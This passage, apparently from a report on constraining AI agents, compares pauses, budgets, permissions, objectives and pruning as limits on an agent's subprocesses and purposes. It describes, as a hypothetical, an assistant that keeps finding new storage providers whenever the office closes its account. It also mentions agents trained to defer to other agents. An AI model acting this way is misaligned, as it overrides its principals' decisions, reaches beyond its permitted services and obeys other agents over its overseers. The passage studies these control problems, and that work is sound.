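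A pause stops the subprocesses that depend on the model and gives people time to change permissions, objectives or training. It doesn't change the model itself, so if training has given an agent a habit of deferring to other agents, it will still defer when it restarts unless the developer retrains it during the pause. A pause also requires people to notice a problem and accept the delay, which is harder for a company whose competitors keep going.

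### Which limits restrain purposes

The limits that are easiest to measure mostly restrain subprocesses, as the table shows.

| Limit | Effect on subprocesses | Effect on purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Caps the total they can use | Makes a purpose harder to pursue if the pursuit is expensive |
| Coordination | Lowers the return on each extra one | Almost none |
| Permissions | Rule out some kinds entirely | Block some routes to an outcome |
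| Objectives | Make surplus activity unprofitable | Can give a goal an end, and can discourage unwanted purposes that lead to extra costs in training |
| Pruning | Removes those that fail a test or expire | Removes old subgoals in notes and jobs, but not in the model |
| Withdrawal | Stops those that depend on the model | Interrupts the pursuit and allows time for retraining |

Only the design of objectives directly affects what a system pursues, and it depends on how well the developer specified the bound. Pruning is the next most direct limit, because it can delete a stored subgoal. The other limits can keep a system small without affecting its purposes. For example, an assistant that makes one permitted backup an hour, for 7.20 a month, is well within any reasonable budget and has nothing to coordinate. If it also finds a new provider whenever the office closes the storage account, it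 has a lasting purpose even though it has only one subprocess.
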